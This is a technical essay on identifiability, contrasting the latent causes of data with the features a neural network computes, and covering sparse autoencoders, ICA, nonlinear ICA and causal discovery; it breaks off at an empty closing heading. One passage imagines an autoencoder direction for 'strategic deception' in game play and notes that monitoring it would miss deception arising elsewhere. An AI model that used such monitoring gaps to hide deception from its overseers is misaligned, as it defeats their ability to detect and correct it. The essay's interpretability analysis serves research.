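# Latent causes of data and features computed by a neural network: two identifiability problems

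## Causes of data, features of networks, and what it means to identify them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. These examples might be photographs, which depend on the objects in front of the camera and the light that fell on them, or sentences, which depend on what their writers had in mind. Variables like these, which helped produce the data but do not appear in it, are the latent causes of the data. A trained network computes intermediate numbers from each photograph or sentence before producing its output.

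Statisticians and machine-learning theorists have proved theorems about when observed data are enough to recover the latent, or hidden, causes of those data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, want to find the quantities a network computes with. They often borrow these theorems, along with the theorists' word for success, *identifiability*. Whether the borrowing is justified depends on what each group is trying to identify.

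### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this process as a recursion in *Position*. The zeroth stage is the input, $a^{(0)} = x$, and every later stage is a fixed function of the one before it, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. The last layer gives the output. The vector $a^{(l)}$, called the activation at layer $l$, is the list of numbers that the network holds at that layer for that input. In a large language model, it contains thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment.

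The recursion has no random step, so a network of this kind is deterministic. With the weights fixed, the same input gives the same activations on every forward pass, which is one run from input to output. Activations therefore differ only because inputs differ. When a chatbot answers the same question in two ways, the cause is usually a random draw among possible next words, which happens after the last layer.

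The obvious way to read an activation would be one coordinate at a time, but single coordinates often respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call the underlying idea the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a weighted sum,

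$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation, each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept in the present input. If "pink" has a direction, then projecting an activation onto it should measure how much pink the input contains, and adding more of it should push the network's behaviour towards pink things. The weak form makes this claim for some concepts only. The evidence favours the weak form: researchers have steered models by adding single directions, but they have also found representations that curve or that spread over several interacting subspaces. A companion hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks pack in more concept directions than the activation has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and projecting onto one picks up some of the others.

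### What a sparse autoencoder does

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling such directions apart. It is a small second network, trained on a large collection of activations from the first. An encoder turns each activation $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $Dz$, a sum of the columns of a learned matrix $D$, the dictionary, each multiplied by its coefficient. In the basic version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average over all activations of

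$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values of the coefficients, which penalizes the autoencoder for using many directions at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The sparsity penalty matters because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Joshi and colleagues point out that any invertible remixing of the coefficients after the encoder can be undone before the decoder, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. For example, an activation that is one unit long and lies along a single dictionary direction has coefficients (1, 0) and a penalty of 1. If the two dictionary directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the same activation needs coefficients of about (0.71, 0.71), which reconstruct it equally well but raise the penalty to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours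 the first dictionary. However, halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every dictionary column would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the columns at length one.

An objective that favors some sparse decompositions over others may still not single one out. Joshi and colleagues note that several different sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the objective, so a low value does not establish that an SAE has found *the* decomposition.

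The formula has no term for the state of the world when the photograph was taken, or for what the later layers do with $h$. If a layer contains a number that no later layer reads, the SAE must still reconstruct it, since it is part of the activation, and may well use a dictionary direction for it. An activation feature is a component that describes the activations well, whether or not the network uses it. A computed feature is a quantity that the network derives from its input and uses in later computation, though what counts as "using" is disputed. An SAE finds activation features, some of which may also be computed features, but its training objective does not measure whether the network uses them.

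### Identifiability, with a lamp

Asking about latent causes requires a generative model, which describes how the causes produce the data, usually with some random noise. Without noise, the model is a function $x = g(c)$ from causes $c$ to data $x$. The theorist observes only $x$, usually does not know $g$, and wants to infer $c$.

Suppose a lamp of strength $L$ shines on a surface of reflectance $R$, the fraction of light that the surface sends back, and a camera records one pixel of brightness $L \times R$. Both causes lie between 0 and 1. A lamp of 0.8 on a surface of 0.5 gives a brightness of 0.4, and so does a lamp of 0.5 on a surface of 0.8. Any lamp strength from 0.4 to 1 can give this brightness with a matching reflectance. Neither cause can be below 0.4, but the pixel does not determine which pair produced it. Researchers who try to separate surfaces from lighting in photographs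 have long worked with this problem. *Albedo Drift* (2026) credits Barrow and Tenenbaum with the point that one intensity confounds reflectance and illumination.

More data of the same kind would not help. A million photographs of the scene would fix the brightness at 0.4 to more decimal places but leave the lamp and the surface as uncertain as before. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether more than one answer would remain possible even with unlimited data. A problem of estimation concerns how close one can get to the answer with finite data. For example, ten tosses of a bent coin give a poor estimate of its probability of heads, but enough tosses will distinguish it from a coin with a different probability, because the two differ in their long-run frequencies. Theorists treat identifiability and estimation separately, and *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation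 models* (2023), an exposition of identifiability theory, gives estimation methods very little attention.

In the textbook definition, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always give different probability distributions over the observable data. That is often too much to ask, and theorists usually settle for less. *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) gives the weaker condition in one line:

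$$p_{\theta}(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \sim \theta' .$$

A model is identifiable "up to" an equivalence class if any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that predict the same data are equivalent, written $\theta \sim \theta'$. The relation $\sim$ specifies in advance which differences between settings to ignore, and all the settings equivalent to one another form an equivalence class.

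To see how this works, suppose a second surface under the same lamp gives a pixel of brightness 0.2. If the lamp is 0.8, the reflectances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the lamp is 0.5, they are 0.8 and 0.4. The lamp's brightness is still unknown, but in both cases the first surface reflects twice as much as the second. *Intrinsic PAPR* (2024) states the general result for whole images, that reflectances $A$ with lighting $S$ are exactly as valid as $\gamma A$ with $S/\gamma$ for any positive $\gamma$. In this example, $\gamma$ is 1.6. The reflectances are therefore identifiable up to a common scale, which is enough to tell which of two tiles is darker but not to match their paint. The result also assumes that the lamp lit both surfaces equally, which the pixels cannot confirm. Without that assumption, the ratio is not identifiable either. The theorems about latent causes are far more elaborate, but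 their uniqueness results also depend on assumptions about how the data arose.

Suppose a network takes one pixel, subtracts 0.3 from its brightness, and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. For the pixel of brightness 0.4, it computes 0.1 and outputs 1. This description of the computation is complete, but it doesn't help us decide between the strong lamp on the dark surface and the weak lamp on the light one. If we learned from the photographer's notes that the lamp's strength was 0.8, we could conclude that the reflectance was 0.5, but the description of the network would stay the same.

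Data can also identify something about their causes that a network does not compute. When the same network runs on each of the two pixels in turn, it outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The two brightnesses are enough to identify the ratio of the reflectances, which is 2, but the network never computes a ratio.

The example is unrealistic in one respect, because nobody can read off a language model's computation this way. But this difficulty differs from that of identifying the lamp, which cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from the pixel alone. A researcher who has a network's weights can inspect every activation and can also intervene, by setting an activation to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. It is still hard to find a description in terms of a manageable number of quantities, and to show that a rival description would not do as well.

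### Two questions under one name

So there are two questions. Which hidden variables produced the data? And which quantities does this network compute and use?

The phrase "the true features" can refer to the answer to either question, and the literature uses it for both. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) writes $z$ for the latent variables behind the data and lists the names various fields give them, including sources, factors of variation, concepts and features. Interpretability researchers also use "features" for what they find inside networks. The paper's argument gives a reason to equate the two. One function maps latent variables to data, and another maps data to activations. An earlier theorem gives conditions under which the activations of a network trained to classify are a linear function of the latent variables. Sparse coding, the family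 of methods that includes SAEs, could then undo the linear mixing and recover the latent variables up to order and scale. If every step holds, a dictionary learned from activations is a list of the causes of the data.

Klindt and colleagues concede that the assumption of a generative process is "somewhat controversial", and that more people accept a weaker view on which features are things one can extract from data. They argue that their theory works on both views, given a suitable invertibility condition. But even on the weaker view, a feature is defined as a function of the data, without reference to the network. In the lamp example, the ratio of two brightnesses is such a function, and anyone can extract it from the data even though the threshold network does not.

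The survey by Barez and colleagues gives "feature" a different pair of meanings. It defines a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, which is close to the second question. In its discussion of identifiability, it supposes that some sparse process generated the activations, $h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, with a true dictionary $D^*$ and noise $\epsilon$, and asks whether an SAE would recover $D^*$ and $z^*$. These "true" features are components of a hypothetical process that generates activations. They are not causes in the world, and their definition does not require later layers to use them. The survey adds the condition "if such features exist" and advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. This is good advice, but it does not specify which of the targets the decomposition approximates.

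In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) trace the term "identifiable" to both mathematical statistics and econometrics. In econometrics, Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution. Their question assumes that a true structure exists and lies within the model. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues accordingly separate two properties for neural networks, both defined for unlimited data. Statistical identifiability means that every optimal training run yields the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latent causes of the data, again up to a simple transformation.

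Researchers can test the first property by training twice and comparing the results, but the second is harder to check. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) observe that interpretability work often frames identifiability as recovering the "true" data-generating concepts, and that nobody can evaluate this without access to those concepts. They therefore define identifiability for SAEs as agreement between runs, up to the order and sign of the dictionary directions. Neither property requires the network to use the direction. Two training runs could agree perfectly on a direction that matches a real cause in the world, even if no later layer reads it.

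This leaves two problems. One is whether theorems about the latent causes of data apply to the quantities inside a network. Many of these theorems assume that the data were generated from hidden variables drawn at random, often with independent noise for each. A network's activations are computed from the input by fixed arithmetic, and it is not obvious what would correspond to the hidden variables or the noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that no general result about networks yet establishes that recovered features are a model's unique and complete internal vocabulary.

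The other problem would remain even if the theorems did apply. Suppose an analyst provably recovers a latent cause, such as the strength of the lamp, from a network's activations. The activations then carry information about the lamp's strength, but the network may not use it to compute its output. The output might be the same if that information were erased.

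## What theorems about latent causes assume

In the lamp example, a single brightness could not determine two unknown causes. A theorem about latent causes assumes enough that only one answer fits the data, apart from differences the theorist chooses to ignore.

Theorists start from a generative model $x = g(c)$ with latent causes $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$, and call $g$ the mixing function. They then choose a class of allowed models by restricting the probability distribution of the causes, the function $g$, or both. In the simplest theorems, the conclusion is that if two models in the class predict the same distribution of data, their causes match one to one:

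$$\hat{c}_i = a_i \, c_{\pi(i)}, \qquad a_i \neq 0 .$$

Here $c$ and $\hat{c}$ are the causes in the two models, $\pi$ is a reordering, and each $a_i$ is a change of scale. Theorists call this recovery "up to permutation and rescaling". When the mixing is nonlinear, they usually accept the weaker result $\hat{c}_i = h_i(c_{\pi(i)})$, where $h_i$ is an invertible function. The recovered scale may then stretch some ranges of the true cause's values and squeeze others, but each recovered cause still depends on only one true cause.

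The guarantee covers only models inside the class. If the real process lies outside it, a fitted model can predict the data perfectly and still have the wrong causes.

### Independent causes in a linear mixture

Suppose two people talk in a room while two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, so $x = Ac$, where $x$ is the recordings, $c$ is the voices (the latent causes), and $A$ is a matrix of unknown weights. Recovering $c$ from $x$ is the standard problem of independent component analysis (ICA). Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, lists three conditions under which the solution is unique up to order, sign and scale: the causes are statistically independent, none has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and $A$ is square and invertible.

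The Gaussian case fails because of a symmetry. An analyst can always rescale and recombine the recordings until they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. After this step, which Aalto University's *What is Independent Component Analysis* demonstrates on example signals, the only thing left to find is a rotation. But two independent Gaussian causes with unit variance have the joint density

$$p(c_1, c_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{c_1^2 + c_2^2}{2}\right),$$

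which depends only on the distance from the origin. The points (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) are equally far out, and both have a density of about 0.059. A scatter plot of the causes is therefore a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If we rotate the causes by 45 degrees and adjust $A$ to compensate, the recordings have exactly the same distribution. Counting gives the same verdict. Covariances determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution completely, and two recordings have three of them (two variances and one covariance), while $A$ has four unknown entries.

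Now suppose that each cause is uniform between −1 and 1. The scatter plot is a filled square. Knowing one coordinate tells us nothing about the other, because every vertical slice through the square has the same height. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on a corner, and the coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When the first coordinate is close to its maximum of 1.41, the second must be close to 0, but when the first is 0, the second can be anywhere from −1.41 to 1.41. An analyst who looks for independent coordinates will reject this rotation and accept only quarter turns, which bring the square back onto itself by swapping the axes or flipping their signs.

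Hyvärinen gives a discrete version, with four equally likely points at (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but if the first is −1, the second must be 0. Rotating the points by 45 degrees moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71), where the coordinates are independent.

The same argument works for other shapes because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts. The least Gaussian directions are therefore the original causes. One Gaussian cause can still be identified because the others fix its axis, but two Gaussian causes span a plane in which every rotation fits the data equally well. *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that slightly non-Gaussian causes may behave like Gaussian ones at the sample sizes typical of brain imaging or gene expression. This is an estimation problem that more data would solve.

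*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* gives a short proof that assumes positive density. For independent variables, the logarithm of the joint density is a sum of one-variable terms, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. A Gaussian log-density is quadratic and has a constant second derivative, so the mixed derivatives stay zero under every rotation. Any other smooth log-density has a second derivative that varies, so the mixed derivatives stay zero everywhere only under reorderings and sign changes. However, the logarithm exists only where the density is positive, and the uniform density is zero outside the square. The theorem still holds for the square, by an older and more general argument due to Darmois and Skitovich. Positive density can therefore be an assumption that simplifies one proof, and violating it does not by itself refute the conclusion.

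### Why the result fails for nonlinear mixing

Independence and non-Gaussianity are no longer enough to identify the latent causes when $g$ can be any smooth, invertible function. A construction that goes back to Darmois in the 1950s shows this.

Given the heights and weights of a large population, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Someone heavier than 70% of people 180 cm tall gets 0.7, and so does someone heavier than 70% of people 160 cm tall. This relative weight has the same uniform distribution at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and relative weight therefore qualify as two independent causes of the data. If we start from weight instead, weight and relative height qualify just as well.

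The new coordinates are $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$ and $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$, and the construction extends to any number of variables. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) restates the general theorem that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999: some transformation turns any random vector into independent uniform components, and the first component can be a function of $x_1$ alone. Whichever variable an analyst measured first would then count as a latent cause, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call absurd. Assuming a particular non-Gaussian distribution does not help, because a further transformation can give each component any distribution.

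Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for machine learning. For any two or more independent causes with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions that leave their joint distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. If two causes are uniform between 0 and 1, one such function converts each to the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. The result is again uniform on the square, whereas rotating the original pair directly would tilt the square and change the distribution. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, while (0.9, 0.5) moves to about (0.82, 0.82), so a change in the first cause alone now changes both coordinates.

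Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate the causes of images without using labels. Random seeds and tuning settings affected the outcome more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true causes. They leave open that a method could succeed by exploiting structure in real data, but their theorem shows that the method must assume such structure and the data must have it.

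### Four ways to restore uniqueness

The percentile construction needs only one distribution to work on. If an analyst also observes some variable $u$ that changes the distribution of the causes, the same unmixing function has to produce independent components at every value of $u$, which is much harder to fake. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, built a general framework on this idea, in which $u$ might be the time, the history of a time series or other available information. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended it to noisy data and to cases with fewer causes than measurements. They assume that the causes are independent given $u$,

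$$p(c \mid u) = \prod_i p_i(c_i \mid u),$$

that each factor belongs to an exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussians), that $g$ never maps two settings of the causes to the same data, and that $u$ changes the causes in enough different ways.

Two Gaussian causes recorded in three sessions show what "enough" means. Their variances are (1, 1) in the first session, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. The analyst cannot detect a 45-degree rotation of the causes in the first session. In the second, the rotated coordinates have a covariance of 1.5, so they are dependent and the analyst can reject them. If the variances had been (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the data would have formed a round cloud in every session, and more sessions of that kind would not have helped. In general, with $n$ causes and $k$ adjustable parameters for each, the theorem requires $nk + 1$ values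 of $u$, and the $nk$ changes in the parameters relative to the first value must be linearly independent. Five causes whose means and variances both change therefore require eleven values of $u$.

The theorem covers curved remixings as well as rotations, because the contribution of $g$ cancels when we compare two sessions. In the noiseless case with as many measurements as causes, the log-density of the data is the log-density of the causes plus a term for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around each point. That term is unknown but the same in every session, so subtraction removes it:

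$$\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x \mid u_0) = \sum_i \big[\log p_i(c_i \mid u) - \log p_i(c_i \mid u_0)\big].$$

Only a sum with one term per cause remains on the right, and enough sessions give enough equations to solve for the terms. This step assumes that $g$ stays the same across sessions and that the densities are positive.

Even then, some causes stay mixed. If they are Gaussian and $u$ shifts only their means, rotating the causes and their means together leaves the data unchanged, so the axes remain unknown. In the simplest variance-based models, only the square of each cause can be recovered, so 2 and −2 cannot be distinguished. Khemakhem and colleagues had also claimed a version for discrete data but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible there too. On synthetic data with five causes and forty segments, their method's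 components had an average correlation above 95% with the true causes, while three methods that ignored $u$ failed. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the theorems do not specify how many samples practitioners need.

Experiments can supply the same kind of variation. An intervention on one cause creates a new environment, and the environment's label can serve as $u$. Joshi and colleagues note that theorems in causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data, typically require data from several interventions. They also discuss sparse shift autoencoders, relatives of the SAE that learn from pairs of samples differing in a few unknown concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the variation is too limited for the method to recover them separately, though it still provably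 recovers something.

Another approach is to assume that each cause influences only a few of the measurements. Suppose one sensor responds to $c_1$, another to $c_2$, and a third to their sum, so that a diagram of the system has four arrows from causes to sensors. After a 45-degree rotation of the causes, the first two sensors depend on both new causes and the third on only one, which makes five arrows. Most other rotations need six. An analyst who prefers the fewest arrows therefore recovers the original axes, even if both causes are Gaussian. The preference for fewer arrows determines this choice, and it gives the right answer only if the real system is the sparsest one that fits.

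This sparsity differs from that of an SAE, which limits how many directions are used for a single input. The sensor argument concerns which causes affect which measurements, and a cause that affects only two measurements may still be active in every sample.

Finally, a theorist can restrict $g$ itself. Hyvärinen notes in his annotated list, *Publications*, that the 1999 paper with Pajunen already proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. It is hard to restrict $g$ enough without making it linear. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* shows, for instance, that a smooth $g$ that preserves all small distances and angles can only be a rotation or reflection followed by a shift. Milder restrictions, such as requiring $g$ to be made of linear pieces, have yielded theorems that still allow $g$ to be nonlinear.

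### When causes influence each other

Hidden causes are often not independent. The weather affects both the light in a photograph and what people in it are wearing. Structural equation models describe such dependence with one equation per variable. In the linear version that Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, study, each variable, hidden or observed, follows

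$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} a_{ij} V_j + \varepsilon_i .$$

The set $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ contains the parents (direct causes) of $V_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is exogenous noise, a random input specific to $V_i$.

The noise can reveal the direction of causation. Let $x_2 = x_1 + e_2$, where $x_1$ and the noise $e_2$ are independent and uniform with equal variance. To test the reversed model, in which $x_2$ causes $x_1$, an analyst would predict $x_1$ from $x_2$. The best linear prediction is $x_2/2$, which leaves an error of $(x_1 - e_2)/2$. Up to scale, $x_1 + e_2$ and $x_1 - e_2$ are the coordinates of the tilted square, the square after a 45-degree rotation. They are uncorrelated but dependent, so the error is not independent of $x_2$ and the reversed model fails. With Gaussian variables, the error would be independent of $x_2$ and both directions would fit. Without $e_2$, the two variables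 would be equal, and no distribution of $x_1$ could reveal which caused the other.

Inferring a causal graph from dependences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Cold weather cools a house, but it also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the two effects cancel exactly, indoor temperature is independent of the weather, and an analyst would wrongly leave the connection out of the graph. Dong and colleagues defend their version of the assumption by noting that the coefficients that cancel exactly form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random would almost never do so. This is a good argument when nobody chose the coefficients, but a weaker one for a thermostat, which engineers design to cancel the effect of the weather.

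A hidden variable must also leave enough traces. Suppose a hidden $L$ with unit variance has four observed children, meaning direct effects, with coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 1. Their noise terms are independent, so the covariance of any two children is the product of their coefficients. The covariances of the first two children with the last two form the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

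whose determinant, $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 6$, is zero. The second row is twice the first because a single variable carries all the dependence between the two pairs. With too few children this trace disappears, and Dong and colleagues give an example in which a graph without any hidden variable accounts for the same evidence. Their condition for a single hidden variable is at least two children with no other parents, plus at least two further neighbours in the graph. Even then, the method recovers the graph only up to a class of graphs that imply the same independences, so the direction of some arrows may stay open.

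Theorems about latent hierarchies, in which hidden variables influence other hidden variables over several levels, build on these ingredients. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of Xie and colleagues (2022) and Huang and colleagues (2022) as limited to linear relations. Kong and colleagues (2023) prove a nonlinear theorem, but it guarantees recovery of hidden variables only in groups, so variables within a group may remain mixed.

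The 2025 theorem concerns the identification of individual variables in nonlinear hierarchies. It assumes that the concepts at any level, together with independent exogenous variables, determine the image, and that the image determines them. The exogenous variables are necessary because a high-level concept such as "cat" does not fix the position of every whisker. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, smooth densities and enough variation, much as the auxiliary-variable theorems do. Finally, every parent concept must have some set of children with no other parent in common. If knights and horses always appeared together, the theorem would not separate them. In this model the arrows run from parts to wholes, so a wheel helps cause a car. Kong and colleagues note that many earlier proofs do not work in this direction.

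Their theorem uses some form of all six assumptions in the table below. Linear ICA needs only invertible mixing, besides independent and non-Gaussian causes.

| Assumption | Work it does in the proofs | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous noise | Lets each variable vary while its parents stay fixed, which separates it from them and can reveal the direction of causation | Causal graphs and hierarchies. In ICA, the independent causes are themselves the random inputs, and noise added to the data is optional |
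| Positive density | Lets the proof take logarithms and subtract the log-densities of two environments at the same point | Auxiliary-variable and nonlinear hierarchy theorems. Linear ICA has a proof without it |
| Faithfulness | Rules out exact cancellations, so that an independence or a zero determinant is evidence about the graph | Causal graphs and hierarchies |
| Invertible mixing | Ensures that different causes never give the same data, so that an unmixing function exists | Nearly all of these theorems. The lamp example violates it, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.8 |
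| Causal direction | Determines which independences to expect: two effects of one cause are independent given that cause, but two causes of one effect become dependent given that effect | Hierarchies, where a proof for one direction may fail for the other |
| Sparsity | Excludes remixed causes, because they would need more arrows | Nonlinear hierarchies and some restrictions on $g$. The auxiliary-variable theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues does without it |

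## What counts as a feature that a network computes

Nobody can observe latent causes directly, but anyone with a network's weights can inspect its whole computation. The open question is how to divide that computation into parts.

Take a layer that receives two numbers and passes both on unchanged. Its weight matrix is the identity, which is a sum of two parts in more than one way:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

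In the first division, each part copies one of the two numbers. In the second, one part passes on their average and the other passes on how far each number lies from it. Both divisions give the same output for every input, so no experiment on the whole layer can distinguish them. One more fact from the photographer's notes settled the lamp example, but we already have all the facts about the layer, so we need a criterion for choosing a division.

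### Three definitions

Interpretability researchers work with three criteria, often without saying which.

Under the compression definition, features are the components of the shortest accurate description of the activations. An SAE is trained to find roughly this kind of description.

Under the use definition, features are the components of the activations that later layers use. We can make this more precise by drawing the computation as a graph, with a node for each feature and an arrow from each feature to any other it affects. The features are then whatever division of the activations gives the simplest graph.

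Under the weight definition, a feature must be recognisable from the network's weights. Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, takes this property from toy networks whose only task is to compress many rarely active inputs into fewer dimensions and recover them. In these networks, the weights visibly line up with the feature directions. An SAE finds the same directions, which is unsurprising because the network's task is compression. A language model's task is instead to predict text, so the three definitions may pick out different things.

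### Structure that the network ignores

Suppose a network adds two numbers, and every pair in the data happens to lie on the curve $y = x^2$. The activations include (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). An analyst who notices the curve can describe each pair with one number instead of two. But the network doesn't use the curve. If we give it (2, 7), which is off the curve, it still returns 9.

Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use. Activations are functions of the input, so many of the unused regularities remain in them. A full description of the activations could therefore be harder to find than a full description of the computation.

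Heimersheim imagines a language model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with Wikipedia left out. Someone then trains an SAE on the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the SAE to find a direction for Wikipedia's citation syntax, and perhaps another for its neutral tone. He thinks these are not features of the model, because it was not trained on Wikipedia and so learned no dedicated direction for it.

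No experiment supports this expectation, and the conclusion may be premature. A model that learned features for brackets, dates and reference lists from other documents may respond to Wikipedia's citations with a characteristic mixture of those features. The SAE's direction would then summarise several computed features, even though no later layer uses the mixture as a unit. Training the SAE on the model's own training data would not remove the worry, because a concept can be common in that data without the model using it.

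Heimersheim's other example shows how the difference could matter in practice. An SAE is trained on a model's activations while the model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The SAE finds a direction for "strategic deception", but the model computes with a broader feature for power dynamics, which happens to produce a tight cluster in those games. Monitoring the SAE's direction would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings.

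He therefore proposes a test in which someone is given five SAE directions and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to say which are real. They may study the network and run a single prompt, but not use the dataset. Passing the test may be possible, because in theoretical models of networks that compute with superposed features, the network corrects small errors around its feature directions, and so treats them differently from arbitrary directions. SAE directions also have unusual effects on a model's output, though Heimersheim asks whether this evidence would separate them from an arbitrary decomposition of the same activations.

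Other researchers reply that we can sort the two kinds of feature after finding them, by intervening on each direction or by repeating the search on shuffled data or a network with random weights. The random-weights check would show that the curve $y = x^2$ comes from the data, because the curve also appears in the activations of an untrained network. An intervention might not show this, because moving an activation along the curve from (2, 4) to (3, 9) changes the sum from 6 to 12, so the output responds even though the network has not learned the curve.

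### Directions that cut across the network's own

An SAE can also misdescribe structure that the network does use. Suppose the activations lie on a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 directions can cover the curve in 500 short pieces, with only a few directions active at any point. But the later layers might use only 100 directions, coarser than the SAE's along most of the curve and finer on a few stretches where small differences affect the output. Some of the 500 would resemble some of the 100, but most would not, and we can't tell from the activations alone which stretches matter. At the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, SAEs do cut the curve that encodes each word's position in the text into such pieces.

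The sparsity penalty causes a different mismatch. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, perpendicular and one unit long, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four directions can reconstruct every activation exactly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active directions per object | Penalty (sum of coefficients) |
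|---|---|---|
| blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The composites win on both counts, so the SAE learns them, although the network uses colour and shape.

An analyst has to examine the later layers to tell whether the four activations should be split into colour and shape or into composites. The activations form a two-by-two pattern, which suggests colour and shape, but they would look exactly the same if later layers stored separate facts about blue squares and red circles, in which case the composites would be the right division.

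Some researchers see little harm in this. To learn how much "blue" matters to a later layer, an analyst can combine the effects of "blue square" and "blue circle", and descriptions at several levels of detail may be useful. These researchers think an SAE has mostly succeeded if it reveals which human concepts a network represents. One problem is that the same argument applies to individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations without error, and every feature is some combination of them, yet researchers turned to SAEs because they could not make sense of the combinations. A readable dictionary is clearly better than a list of neurons. It shows what information is present, but working out how the network computes with that information still requires finding the right combinations.

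A layer can also create directions as a by-product. Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. Each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises linearly, and the next layer adds the ten outputs with fixed weights. The activation has ten dimensions, but the next layer uses only one number, the weighted sum. Changing the activation along the nine directions perpendicular to the weight vector therefore has no effect downstream.

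Three neurons are enough to show the effect. Write $r(z)$ for $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$r(x) + 2\,r(x-1) + 2\,r(x-2)$$

equals $x^2$ at $x = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$. At $x = 3$ the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. An activation of (5, 1, 1) would also give 9. The direction that matters is (1, 2, 2), in which the first neuron has the least weight. Across the four inputs, however, the activations vary most along a direction of about (1, 0.74, 0.33), in which the first neuron has the most. An analyst who looked for the main pattern in the activations would pick the wrong direction.

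In this case the remedy is easy because we can read the output weights directly. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations also gives (1, 2, 2) for every input. Both remedies use information about the next layer, and both are much harder to apply if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each, and writes the results into 10,000 dimensions. The functions then have to share neurons. An SAE would find many directions that respond when some function's input is present, and these would look meaningful to a person reading examples, but few would align with the directions the next layer uses.

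### SAEs of different sizes

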